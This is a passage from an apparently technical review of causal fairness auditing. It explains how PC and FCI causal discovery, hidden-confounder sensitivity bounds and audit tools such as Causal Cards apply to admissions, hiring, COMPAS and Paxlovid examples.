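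In the first analysis, Berarducci and colleagues attribute most of the gap to a direct effect of gender. In the second, they attribute almost all of it to confounding by family relationship and find no substantial discrimination. That conclusion is doubtful because the values of the relationship variable include "husband" and "wife", so among married couples there are hardly any men and women with the same value to compare. Treating relationship as a confounder also assumes that gender has no effect on it. The observed gap also differs between the analyses, although it should not depend on the graph. This may be because of how the tool fills in rare combinations.

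FairMind instructs the language model to use only the variables and numbers it receives. This makes invented results less likely, but it gives the model no basis for suggesting that the user left out something important. A fluent report could easily make either analysis seem conclusive.

Kareem and Çeliktaş also designed their method as an auditing system. Before using a model, a lender must publish its causal graph and say which paths it considers acceptable. A digital signature then links each decision to that graph, so the lender cannot switch to a more favourable one after a complaint. This helps prevent dishonesty, but it doesn't ensure that the original graph is correct. In their study, two experts drew the graph independently and mostly agreed, but they could both have missed the same cause. A lender that chooses its own graph also has an incentive to leave out any arrow that would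 count against it.

Zanna and colleagues propose attaching a "Causal Card" to each audit. The card records the graph, the known omissions, whether the finding survives under other plausible graphs, and what the institution did in response. An auditor can mark a finding as unresolved instead of having to declare the system fair or unfair. In the two-department case, the card would have helped only if someone had thought of preparation and written it down.

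The result of an audit can depend heavily on which causal graph it uses. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, a 2026 case study of heart failure, replacing an expert's graph with one learned from the data changed a measure of the spurious effect from positive to strongly negative. Using several graphs reduces the dependence on any one of them. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) repeatedly learn graphs from resampled data, within limits set by experts, and report a range for the fairness measure instead of a single value. The range can show whether the result depends on the graph, but it covers only the graphs that the learning method produces.

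## Can the causal graph be learned from the data?

Causal discovery means working out a causal graph from records instead of asking an expert to draw it. Each graph implies that certain variables are independent, either outright or among cases that share the value of another variable. Records do not show causes directly, but an analyst can test them for these independences and discard the graphs that don't fit. The search has to be automatic because even ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs, as Valério and colleagues point out.

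### How the PC algorithm works

One of the oldest discovery methods is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Suppose an employer offers job applicants a training course by lottery and assigns their interviewers at random. The course and the interviewer both affect an applicant's interview score, and the score alone determines who gets an offer. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, work through a graph of this shape. The steps are:

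1. Link every pair of variables, without arrows. Four variables give six links.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent. The link between course and interviewer goes.
3. Remove the link between any two variables that become independent when a third is held fixed, then when two others are, and so on. Among applicants with the same score, neither the course nor the interviewer is related to getting an offer, so two more links go.
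4. Look for colliders. Course and interviewer are both linked to score but not to each other, and they were independent without holding score fixed. If score were a mediator or a confounder between them, they would have been associated until we fixed it. So score must be a collider: course → score ← interviewer.
5. Add any arrows that now follow. If the offer affected the score, score would be a collider between course and offer too, and those two would have been independent from the start. They were not, so the arrow is score → offer.

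In this case PC recovers the whole graph, but it does so reliably only if the independence tests give correct answers and two further assumptions hold.

The first assumption is causal sufficiency, which means that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. If this holds, two variables that do not directly affect each other will become independent when we fix some set of the others, so a link that remains in every test must be a direct effect. Otherwise, a link may remain because the two variables share a cause that nobody recorded.

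The second assumption, faithfulness, is that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. It fails when effects cancel. In the pay example from the previous section, women's better performance exactly offsets the biased executive's penalty, so sex and pay are independent. PC therefore removes the link between them in its second step, and the discrimination disappears from the graph. Performance is still linked to both, so PC makes it a collider and draws an arrow from pay to performance, which is backwards. An auditor might notice the odd arrow, but reversing it would not restore the missing link.

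### Graphs that the data cannot tell apart

Even when both assumptions hold, several graphs can imply the same independences. Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues (2012), in *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables*, give the standard example, which we can apply to admissions. Suppose that sex and admission are associated overall but independent within each department. Three graphs fit:

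- sex → department → admission
- sex ← department ← admission
- sex ← department → admission

We can rule out the second and third because a person's sex doesn't depend on where they apply. But this relies on knowledge from outside the data, and PC alone would return two links without arrows.

If there are no independences, PC can't orient any links. The medical and plant graphs from the first section both link all three variables, so neither implies any independence. PC would return the same triangle of undirected links for both, and that triangle represents six possible graphs. An auditor couldn't use it to determine whether the third variable was a confounder or a mediator.

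Real data often determine the causal graph only in part. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) applies PC and two other algorithms to the Adult dataset, American census records that researchers often use to study fairness. The algorithms frequently failed to produce a unique graph and left some links without a direction.

### A false arrow

When PC leaves a link undirected, the auditor can see that its direction is unsettled. A hidden confounder can cause a worse problem by making PC draw a false arrow.

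Take the earlier hiring example, in which the employer ignores applicants' politics but favours those from rich families. Suppose that 60% of conservatives and 40% of liberals are rich, and that nobody recorded family background. The employer assigns half the applicants to a strict interviewer and half to a lenient one, at random. The strict interviewer selects 50% of rich applicants and 10% of the others, and the lenient one selects 70% and 30%. The records show this:

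| | Strict interviewer | Lenient interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives selected | 34% | 54% |
| Liberals selected | 26% | 46% |

Belief and interviewer are independent, so PC removes the link between them. Belief is associated with selection, and remains so when we fix the interviewer. The interviewer is also associated with selection, whatever the applicant's beliefs. PC therefore treats selection as a collider and returns

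belief → selection ← interviewer

The arrow from interviewer is correct, but the one from belief is false, because changing an applicant's politics would not change the outcome. An auditor who trusted the arrow from belief would report that the employer gives applicants an eight-point advantage for being conservative. Data on more applicants would only make PC more likely to draw the same graph.

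Colombo and colleagues give a case in which both arrows that PC draws are false. Each outer variable shares a different hidden cause with the middle one, but neither affects it. The only independence is again between the outer two, so PC again draws an arrow from each of them to the middle one.

### How FCI allows for hidden confounders

The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI) drops the assumption of causal sufficiency but keeps faithfulness. It starts much as PC does, but then has to test additional combinations of variables. *Comparison of strategies for scalable causal discovery of latent variable models* explains that this is necessary because fixing a variable's neighbours may no longer be enough to make it independent of another variable. FCI also uses more kinds of marks than PC, including a small circle at the end of a link where the independences do not determine whether there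 is an arrowhead.

| FCI's output | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A affects B, directly or through other variables, and B does not affect A |
| A ↔ B | Neither affects the other, and they share a hidden cause |
| A o→ B | B does not affect A; A may affect B, or they may share a hidden cause, or both |
| A o–o B | The direction is unsettled at both ends |

These meanings assume that selection has not distorted the data. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Spirtes, Meek and Richardson, 2013) shows that FCI still applies when selection has distorted the data, but its output must be read differently and generally contains less information. For instance, A → B could then mean that A affects whether a case gets into the records. This would matter for police stops, where race may affect who appears in the data.

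For the hiring records, FCI returns belief o→ selection ←o interviewer. The arrowhead correctly shows that selection does not affect anyone's politics, but the circle leaves open whether politics affects selection, so the auditor's question remains unanswered. Glymour and colleagues point out that no method based only on independences could do better with a pattern like this.

A further variable can sometimes settle the matter. Suppose that the region where applicants grew up influences their politics but has no connection with family wealth. If politics affected selection, applicants from conservative regions would be selected at a different rate. They are not, so region and selection are independent, and FCI returns

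region o→ belief ↔ selection ←o interviewer

The double-headed arrow means that a hidden cause affects both belief and selection, and that belief has no effect on selection. If faithfulness holds, the records alone would be enough to conclude that the employer did not favour conservatives.

Learning the causal graph from the data depends on having a recorded cause of the protected attribute. A dataset can include a cause of political belief, but no ordinary dataset includes a cause of a person's sex. An auditor can partly make up for this by assuming that no variable, recorded or hidden, affects sex. The links between sex and other variables then become arrows pointing away from sex. These arrows establish only that sex has some effect, while an audit of admissions committees must establish whether the effect is direct.

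The three invented universities have identical records, with no independences among sex, department and admission, so FCI links all three pairs with circles at both ends. If we add the order of events and the assumption about sex, the result includes sex → admission for all three universities, even the third, where the committees ignore sex. That link appears at the third because hidden preparation makes sex and admission dependent within departments, and because sex affects admission through the choice of department. The arrow is correct by FCI's definition, but the auditor can't tell from it whether any committee considered sex.

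### A link that vanishes in 4,000 records

So far we have assumed that the independence tests give the right answers. PC and FCI have guarantees for unlimited data, but Glymour and colleagues note that these methods generally provide no error probabilities or confidence intervals for the graph found in a finite sample. According to *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, one wrong test can affect PC's entire output.

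We can check what PC would do with the 4,000 applications at the invented university. Within each department, women's admission rate is three points higher than men's. A standard chi-squared test for whether sex and admission are independent within departments gives a p-value of about 0.23, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. PC would conclude that they are independent and remove the link. With the order of events added, it would return

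sex → department → admission

and an auditor would report that sex affects admission only through the choice of department. At the first university, this would clear committees that penalise every woman by five points. The hidden confounder has shrunk the visible gap to a size that the test can't distinguish from zero.

With ten times as many applications and the same percentages, the test would clearly reject independence and the link would return. The auditor would then find a direct effect of three points in women's favour, which is also wrong because the larger sample corrects only the statistical error, not the causal one.

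### The heart-failure study

*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* compares two audits of the records of 299 patients with heart failure, with gender as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. The first audit uses a causal graph that one medical expert helped draw, and the second uses a graph learned by FCI. Each audit divides gender's effect on death into the direct, indirect and spurious parts described in the previous section.

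| | Expert's graph | Graph learned by FCI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of gender | −6.88% | +3.17% |
| Indirect effect of gender | −4.48% | +5.03% |

Both effects changed sign, partly because the variables had different roles in the two graphs. Ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out at each beat, was a mediator in both, but every other mediator in the expert's graph became a confounder in the learned one. This changed which variables the analysis held fixed and why.

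Neither graph gives an estimate of gender's direct effect that differs clearly from zero, so the estimates' opposite signs don't establish that the direction of the effect depends on the graph. Under the expert's graph, the standard deviations of the direct and indirect effects were above 39%, and the researchers call those estimates unreliable.

The expert's graph is also a doubtful standard. It contained cycles, or loops of arrows, which the usual discovery algorithms rule out. The researchers drew it after the data had been collected, using one expert and the medical literature. PC and FCI found the same 11 links, seven of the 27 in the expert's graph and four that were not in it. The best of the four algorithms tested found ten of the 27. The tests may have missed many weak relationships because there were only 299 patients, but some of the expert's links may also be wrong.

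The agreement between PC and FCI does not rule out hidden confounders, because the comparison checked only which variables were linked. It ignored the marks at the ends of the links, where FCI records possible hidden causes. The later calculation of direct and indirect effects assumed there were no hidden confounders. An audit can therefore start with an algorithm that allows for hidden confounders and still assume there are none when it calculates effects.

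### Carrying the uncertainty into the verdict

If the data fit many graphs, an auditor can calculate the result under each one. Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, found that even slight differences between learned graphs could change a conclusion about discrimination. Several methods published in 2026 try to show how much the conclusion depends on the graph.

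The resampling method that Valério and colleagues published in January usually draws 100 resamples and lists every graph that fits each result. Under each graph, it applies the counterfactual fairness test and counts how many of the model's decisions change.

They first tried this on 1,000 artificial cases with a protected attribute and two other characteristics. The models they audited used only the two characteristics. For a logistic regression, the share of unfavourable decisions that switched when the attribute changed was as follows:

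| What the researchers told the algorithm | Average share that switched | 95% range across graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5% | 0 to 60% |
| Neither characteristic affects the attribute | 57.9% | 50 to 66.7% |
| The attribute does not affect the first characteristic | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |
| The attribute does not affect the second characteristic | 18.4% | 0 to 59.2% |

When the researchers added the plausible assumption that the attribute comes first, an inconclusive result became strong evidence of unfairness. When they instead forbade one arrow, they found almost equally strong evidence of no unfairness. The range in the third row is narrow because they excluded the graphs that would have widened it. Someone who had forbidden a true arrow by mistake could not tell from that row.

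For the COMPAS records of defendants in Florida, Valério and colleagues specified that race, age and sex come before criminal history and do not affect one another. Changing white defendants to African American then switched between 26.5% and 42.2% of predictions that they would not reoffend, depending on the model, even though none of the models used race as an input. For one model, both ends of the 95% range rounded to 28.8%, but that range reflects only uncertainty about the choice of graph. Specifying the order made the graphs differ slightly more in what race affects, even though the range for the verdict on bias narrowed.

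The method assumes there are no hidden confounders, and resampling can't reveal them. In the hiring example, each resample of a large dataset would contain the same association between belief and selection, produced by the same hidden cause. The algorithm would draw the false arrow nearly every time, so the range of estimates would be narrow but wrong.

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, Su, Tan and colleagues look for the best and worst results among the graphs that fit one set of independences. They work out only which variables the protected attribute might affect, so they don't have to list every graph. Their method, too, considers only graphs over the recorded variables. They warn that one reversed arrow in the learned graph can put a variable in the wrong category, so that the bounds cover the wrong set of possibilities.

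*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, February 2026) presents a method in which the user sorts the variables into clusters, such as medical results and physical test scores, and the algorithm learns a graph of the clusters only. This takes far fewer independence tests than learning a graph of the individual variables. The cluster graph may still not settle the direction of every edge, so the method lists the sets of clusters that might be the right ones to adjust for and trains a model to keep unfairness low under the worst of them. Unfairness here means that predictions would change if the protected attribute were set to a different value while any characteristics the user considers legitimate were held fixed.

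On a German credit dataset, Chikahara's method reduced its measure of unfairness from 0.173, for an unrestricted model, to 0.065, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the Adult data, it reduced the measure from 0.030 to 0.014, with some loss of accuracy. Two earlier methods scored 0.015 on the same data, a difference well within the variation between runs. The true graphs for these real datasets are unknown, so the scores rely on graphs from previous studies. The method also assumes that no hidden confounder connects any two features, so its "worst case" covers only graphs without hidden confounders, and unfairness could be greater under a graph with one.

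### The Causal Card and the Adult data

The Causal Card, which Zanna and colleagues proposed in October 2026, can record this kind of disagreement. Besides the items in the previous section, it has fields for the exact fairness claim and for how well the evidence supports it.

Their example asks whether race, sex, age or marital status affects income in the Adult data. They ran three algorithms on the same variables.

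| Algorithm | Hidden confounders allowed? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PC | No | Sex affects income directly and also through variables such as marital status and working hours |
| GES, which searches for the best-fitting graph | No | Sex affects income directly; no path of arrows leads from race to income |
| FCI | Yes | Only marital status has a complete path of arrows to income |

The card marks the finding as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" and lists causes that the census did not record, such as inherited wealth and discrimination in the labour market. That verdict seems right, but the three results should not be treated as independent evidence. PC and GES agree, but both can turn an association into an arrow because they assume that no hidden variable could explain it. FCI does not make that assumption, so its failure to confirm the arrow from sex is not evidence against an effect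 of sex.

An auditor can write down hidden confounders on the card, but the card does not estimate how they would affect the result. Zanna and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general rule for deciding which alternative graphs are plausible enough to include, and they have not tested whether auditors or managers would use the card well.

### What experts and algorithms can rule out

Experts can often rule out arrows that run backwards in time. *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (2024) sorts variables into tiers by date and forbids arrows from later tiers to earlier ones. This can also settle other arrows. In one example, the dates fix two arrows, and two more follow from them. For fairness, the most useful background fact is that nothing in the data affects the protected attribute. Zuo, Wei and colleagues, in *Counterfactual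 Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, prove that if there are no hidden confounders, this fact is enough to determine which other variables the attribute affects. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) adds tiers to FCI, which allows hidden confounders, but it is still an open question whether its rules extract everything that the dates imply.

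Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2025), in *Causal graphs and fairness in machine learning*, found that including the background knowledge normally available in fairness problems made both the learned graphs and the resulting assessments more accurate. But experts can be wrong, and an algorithm that treats their mistakes as facts will base the rest of the graph on them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Causal Discovery Under Imperfect Structural Constraints*, report that existing methods perform substantially worse when some of the constraints are false and nobody knows which. Constraints based on dates are among the safest. Leaving out an arrow for other reasons is riskier, as the credit example in the previous section showed.

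An algorithm can test some of an expert's claims. If a university's expert says that sex affects admission only through department and that there are no hidden confounders, then sex and admission must be independent within each department. If 40,000 applications showed a three-point gap within departments, an auditor could reject the expert's graph, but could not tell from the gap alone which of the two claims was false. The instrumental-variable inequalities can in principle distinguish these possibilities, though they could not at Berkeley.

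Experts also know things that are not in the data. FCI can sometimes reveal that two variables share a hidden cause, but a professor who has read applications could say that the cause is preparation, and might know where to find a record of it. If the invented universities added a column for preparation, the independence tests could begin to tell them apart. At the third university, sex and admission would become independent among equally prepared applicants to the same department, so the graph would no longer have a link between them. At the first, women would be five points behind men in every such comparison.

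## What can an audit conclude when hidden confounders cannot be ruled out?

If the invented university can't supply a record of preparation, the auditor can still work out how much difference preparation could make, which gives a range of possible effects instead of a single estimate. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (Javurek, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) defines such a range using a sensitivity parameter, Γ, which limits how strong the hidden confounder may be. The range runs from the smallest effect to the largest among all causal models that fit the data and respect the limit. It widens as Γ rises.

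A claim about the direction of an effect stands only if the whole range lies on one side of zero. At the university, women's admission rate is three points higher than men's in each department. By the omitted-variable formula, preparation can shift this gap by its effect on admission times the difference between the shares of women and men who are well prepared. If the auditor accepts that preparation raises the chance of admission by at most 40 points, these direct effects are possible:

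| Largest difference in the share who are prepared | Possible direct effect of being a woman |
|---|---|
| None | +3 points |
| 5 percentage points | +1 to +5 points |
| 7.5 percentage points | 0 to +6 points |
| 20 percentage points | −5 to +11 points |

If the auditor assumed that preparation differed by at most five percentage points, they would wrongly report that the departments favour women. The real difference is 20 points, and the real effect is −5. The range is reliable only if the assumed limit is realistic.

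### How far can a fair predictor drift?

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) asked how unfair a counterfactually fair model could become if its causal graph left out a hidden confounder. They returned to the law school data, using a graph in which race affects college grades and entrance test scores, and grades also affect test scores. They subtracted the values that the graph's equations predict from each student's grades and test score, and used only the remainders to predict first-year grades. If the graph is right, changing a student's race would not change the remainders or the prediction.

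But something unrecorded, such as skill at taking exams, might raise both grades and test scores, and the two remainders would then be correlated. To see how much this matters, Kilbertus and colleagues:

1. choose a correlation p and refit the equations with that correlation built in;
2. use the new equations to calculate the grades and test score each student would have had as a member of another racial group;
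3. feed those values into the original model and average the squared change in its prediction.

With more than two such variables, a computer searches for the correlations, all within a limit p_max, that make the average change largest.

In the law school data, the average change jumped as soon as p moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose faster. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the jump came from a slightly wrong model and the final rise from numerical instability. A 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, with three correlated measures of satisfaction, showed a similar pattern. In both datasets, the change stayed below the unfairness of ordinary models at every level of confounding. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers measured the ordinary models' unfairness as the distance from the fair model's predictions, not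 as the change when race changes.

The hidden confounders in this method affect two mediators, but not race or the outcome. If all the relationships are linear, they do no harm. Suppose belonging to one group lowers grades by one point and test scores by two. A hidden confounder can bias the estimate of how much of the two-point drop in test scores comes through grades, but not the estimate of the total drop. Subtracting the predicted score therefore still removes the effect of race. The drift that Kilbertus and colleagues found must come from the curved relationships they allowed and from details of the fitting. Because they square the changes, their measure can't show which group a drifting model favours.

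### Hidden causes of the protected attribute

*Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) puts bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects in the Standard Fairness Model. It allows three hidden confounders, which link the protected attribute to the outcome, a mediator and a recorded confounder respectively. The bounds assume that learning a hidden confounder's value would multiply or divide the odds that a person belongs to a group by at most a factor Γ, so a Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding.

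The earlier hiring example shows how such a bound works. The employer selected 44% of conservatives and 36% of liberals, but only because conservatives were more often rich. The auditor wants to know what share of the liberals the employer would have selected if they had been conservative. Let r be the conservatives' selection rate. With no mediators and no recorded confounders, the bound reduces to

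max[r/Γ, 1 − Γ(1 − r)] ≤ liberals' rate if conservative ≤ min[Γr, 1 − (1 − r)/Γ]

Among liberals, the kinds of people who succeed can be at most Γ times rarer and the kinds who fail at most Γ times as common, so the rate can't fall below r/Γ or 1 − Γ(1 − r). The lower end of the range is the larger of these two limits, and the upper end follows in the same way. Subtracting the liberals' actual 36% from both ends gives the range for the direct effect.

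| Γ | Possible effect of being conservative |
|---|---|
| 1 | +8 points |
| 1.1 | +4 to +12 points |
| 1.22 | 0 to +18 points |
| 1.5 | −7 to +27 points |

The finding of favouritism holds until Γ reaches 1.22. In this example, 60% of conservatives and 40% of liberals are rich, so the real Γ is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and the range at Γ = 1.5 correctly includes zero. When there are mediators, Schröder and colleagues also bound how common each value of the mediator would be, and combine the two sets of bounds.

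They then trained models to keep even the worst case in each range close to zero. The ranges below are averages over five runs of one test on artificial data, in which a hidden confounder affected both the attribute and the outcome.

| Effect | Ordinary model | Model made fair on the assumption of no hidden confounder | Model made fair in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.06 to 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
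| Indirect | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.04 to −0.02 | −0.02 to −0.01 |
| Spurious | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The worst-case model is clearly fairer than the ordinary one. Its advantage over the model in the middle column is less certain, because that model's direct effect varied between runs by about as much as its average. In separate tests, the bounds contained the true effects whenever Γ was large enough.

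Schröder and colleagues also used a US survey of inmates to predict prison sentences for drug offenders. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the worst-case model predicted sentences of similar length for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in these data, so this result illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

### Records from before a treatment existed

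An auditor can sometimes get useful bounds without assuming any limit on the hidden confounder. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) study decisions about who receives scarce help, such as a new drug. They ask what share of the people who would die without the drug get it, and whether that share differs between racial groups. Doctors may choose patients using unrecorded danger signs, so the hidden confounder affects both the treatment decision and the outcome without treatment.

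The extra data come from a time before the drug was available, or from a place without it. Everyone in those records went untreated, so researchers can estimate the untreated risk of death for patients with any set of recorded characteristics. They must assume that this risk stayed the same after the drug arrived, and that within each group the patients who would die untreated have the same mix of characteristics as before.

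Suppose that 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and that doctors treat 50. Even if those 50 include all ten patients who would have lived, at least 40 of the 90 got the drug. The share is therefore between 44% and 56%. If only 30 would die and doctors treat 30, the share could be anything from zero to 100%, but recorded characteristics can narrow it:

| | Patients | Would die untreated | Treated | Treated among those who would die |
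|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recorded risk | 30 | 27 | 24 | 21 to 24 |
| Low recorded risk | 70 | 3 | 6 | 0 to 3 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30 | 21 to 27 (70% to 90%) |

For tighter bounds, Byun and colleagues add a limit γ. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who would die and those who would live may differ in their chance of treatment by at most a factor of γ. If t is the treatment rate for such patients and r their risk of death, then

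t / [r + γ(1 − r)] ≤ treatment rate among those who would die ≤ t / [r + (1 − r)/γ]

They applied this to Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, using pooled US records from 76 centres, covering about 7.1 million people with confirmed infections. Among eligible outpatients who would have died untreated, the finding that Black patients got the drug less often than white patients holds for any γ up to 1.12, and the finding that they got it less often than Asian patients holds up to 1.2. If few patients would die without treatment, the bounds for each group are roughly t/γ and γt, where t is the group's treatment rate. The treatment rates of Black and white patients must then differ by a factor of at least about 1.25 for their ranges not to overlap at γ = 1.12.

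The assumption of stable risk is questionable because vaccination and new variants kept changing how dangerous an infection was. The study also compares people with equal need, much as Jung and colleagues compared pedestrians of equal risk, and doesn't estimate the effect of race on doctors' decisions.

### Wrong labels, missing people and past policies

An audit may need to report a range for reasons other than hidden confounders. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined three such problems in standard datasets for fairness research. The first is proxy labels, which are recorded outcomes that stand in for the ones that matter, as an arrest may stand in for a crime. The second is selection, which leaves some people out of the data. The third is that past policies can shape outcomes. For instance, if a bank charges one group higher interest, people in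 that group become more likely to default.

Proxy labels affected 69% of the datasets, selection 85% and past policies 85%. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. (The study counts 14 datasets, but its percentages fit 13.)

Fawkes and colleagues assume that an auditor sees only the protected attribute, the outcome and the model's prediction. They allow unseen characteristics to affect the outcome and the prediction, and in some versions also the label or whether a person appears in the data, but not the protected attribute. The researchers state how large a problem might be, such as the share of labels that are wrong, and then compute the most extreme value the fairness measure could take.

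One analysis tested a model trained on the Adult data to satisfy equalized odds, which requires equal error rates for each group among people with the same true outcome. The analysis allowed for up to 5% of the labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. The worst-case violation reached the highest value the measure can take, so the original result was not reliable evidence of fairness. Errors in a small share of a dataset can affect most of a small group. If women with high incomes make up 4% of the records, for example, errors in 5% of the labels could affect all of them.

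Demographic parity was the most robust measure across the datasets. It compares only predictions, so wrong labels can't affect it, but it also doesn't measure whether the predictions are right. Measures of how often a favourable prediction is correct were the most fragile.

Ranges can also be too narrow. When Fawkes and colleagues removed the arrow from the unseen characteristics to the proxy label in an analysis of COMPAS, the range for one error rate shrank to a single number. As in the credit audit with a missing arrow, the precision comes from an assumption that may be false. Fawkes and colleagues recommend first running the analysis with few assumptions, so that the auditor can see which added assumption produces the result.

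### The confounder that earlier bounds leave out

Bhadane and colleagues remark that fairness research mostly overlooks Kruskal's kind of confounder, one that affects both the mediator and the outcome. They are referring to the bounds of Schröder and colleagues and the fairness models those bounds build on.

| Study | What the hidden variable may affect | How the study limits its strength |
|---|---|---|
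| Kilbertus and colleagues | Two mediators | Correlation of at most p_max |
| Schröder and colleagues | The attribute, together with the outcome, a mediator or a recorded confounder | Γ |
| Byun and colleagues | The treatment decision and the outcome without treatment | γ, or no limit |
| Fawkes and colleagues | The outcome and the prediction, and sometimes the label or selection | Size of the label, selection or policy problem |
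| Bhadane and colleagues | The mediator and the outcome | No limit |

The remark is right about Schröder and colleagues. No hidden factor affects sex at the invented university, so an auditor using their method could correctly set every Γ to 1. The range would then shrink to a single value of +3 points, which indicates a preference for women even though the committees penalise them by five points. Raising Γ would widen the range, but the method's guarantee doesn't cover this kind of confounder.

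The remark is less accurate about the wider literature. Plečko and Bareinboim did consider this confounder, although they did not bound the effects that it makes impossible to calculate. Zhihong Cai, Manabu Kuroki, Judea Pearl and Jin Tian had already published the formula behind the Berkeley bounds in a biostatistics journal in 2008, as Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge. Audits still lack a standard method that covers this confounder and also limits its strength, as the simple calculation at the start of this section does.

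In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) use the Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm to learn which graphs fit the data, then discard those that contradict background knowledge. The remaining graphs can include hidden confounders, even ones that affect both a mediator and the outcome. For each graph, they repeatedly draw causal models that fit the records and calculate the fairness measure in each, which gives a range of values for the measure. On the COMPAS data, changing race to African American had a positive spurious effect on the risk score, and changing age from young to old had a negative direct effect.

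Rho and colleagues normally trim the most extreme results from those ranges, for instance to keep the middle 95%. Javurek and colleagues point out that data can't show where the true effect lies between the bounds, so treating some values as more likely than others depends on the analyst's starting assumptions. A trimmed range that lies entirely on one side of zero is therefore weaker evidence than a full range that does.

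### Choosing a plausible strength

Schröder and colleagues suggest choosing Γ by either of the two approaches from the sensitivity analyses described earlier. An auditor can compare the hidden factor with a recorded one, or find the Γ at which the range reaches zero and ask whether that value is believable. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly start from an unacceptable level of unfairness, find the correlation needed to produce it, and leave experts to judge whether that correlation is plausible.

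Byun and colleagues used diabetes as a benchmark because it raises the risk of severe COVID-19. They trained a model to predict who got Paxlovid, changed only the entry for diabetes, and found that the predicted chance of treatment never changed by more than a factor of 1.09. A single hidden factor with no more influence than that can't push γ above 1.09, since the patients who would die and those who would live are both mixtures of people with and without it. The difference between Black and white patients holds for γ up to 1.12, so such a factor could not fully explain it.

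The margin is small, however. Two hidden factors that each changed the chance of treatment by a factor of 1.09 could together change it by a factor of 1.19, enough to overturn the comparison with white patients but not quite enough to overturn the one with Asian patients. Diabetes is also a weak benchmark if it hardly affects treatment in these data. In the study of prosecutors, the conclusion held against some recorded factors but not others. An auditor should therefore report comparisons with the strongest recorded reasons for a decision as well as with a convenient one, and should name those reasons before calculating the range. Even the strongest may be too weak a benchmark if the records lack the main reason for the decisions.

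Calculating the range of possible effects under several assumed strengths of hidden confounding used to require a new calculation for each strength. Javurek and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial datasets to estimate the upper and lower bounds directly, so an analyst can quickly plot how the range widens as the assumed confounding gets stronger. The network handles a hidden confounder that affects both a yes-or-no treatment and an outcome, but it does not separate direct from indirect effects.

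### Can an institution always escape?

If an audit sets no limit on how strong a hidden confounder could be, the range of possible effects will usually include zero. An institution could then answer almost any finding by suggesting an unrecorded cause, and it would benefit from keeping poor records. With ranges as wide as those for Berkeley, it could excuse nearly any conduct.

But a range that includes zero does not show that the institution was fair. In *Testing Partially-Identifiable Causal Queries Using Ternary Tests*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2026) propose tests with three possible answers. For fairness, the answers are that only a fair process could produce this kind of data, that only an unfair one could, or that either could. An ordinary test does not distinguish the third answer, "unidentifiable", from the first. The Berkeley test could never give the first answer, so no university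 could use it to prove that it was fair.

They also show that a test can limit errors uniformly across one of these sets of possibilities only if the set includes its own boundary. Two adjoining sets can't both include their shared boundary, so the auditor has to choose which mistaken verdicts to guard against. That choice should depend on the verdict's consequences. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) separates certifying a violation, where the priority is to avoid false accusations, from screening for one, where missing a real disparity may do more harm than an extra warning. In both cases the auditor first states how large a disparity is tolerable.

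The paper's tests apply to disparities estimated from samples, but the distinction also holds for hidden confounders. Suppose a regulator tolerates a penalty of up to three points against women. At the invented university, the regulator couldn't certify a violation from the range of −5 to +11, because most of it lies above −3, but the part below −3 would justify further investigation.

The institution's explanation must also meet a standard. If a finding survives up to a Γ of 1.22, an employer who disputes it has to name a specific factor that is at least that unevenly distributed between the groups. The employer usually has better access than the auditor to the records that would confirm it. US disparate-impact law already shifts the burden to the defendant in a similar way. Publishing the causal graph in advance, as Kareem and Çeliktaş propose, would make it harder to invent an explanation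 afterwards.

This reply is strongest when the institution could have recorded the missing variable. It would be unfair to punish a university for failing to disprove the influence of something nobody could measure. But committees that read applications can record how well prepared each applicant is, and a regulator faced with a range of −5 to +11 could require them to.

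## Can experiments on the model replace the causal graph?

An auditor who can submit applications can distinguish the three invented universities without the missing data on preparation, even though their admissions records are identical. Suppose the auditor writes a large batch of applications to department 1 at each university, half of them from well-prepared candidates, and tosses a coin to decide which sex to put on each form. The first university's committee will admit 40% of the applicants marked male and 35% of those marked female, which is the true five-point penalty. The second university's committee will favor women by three points, and the third's will admit both sexes at the same rate.

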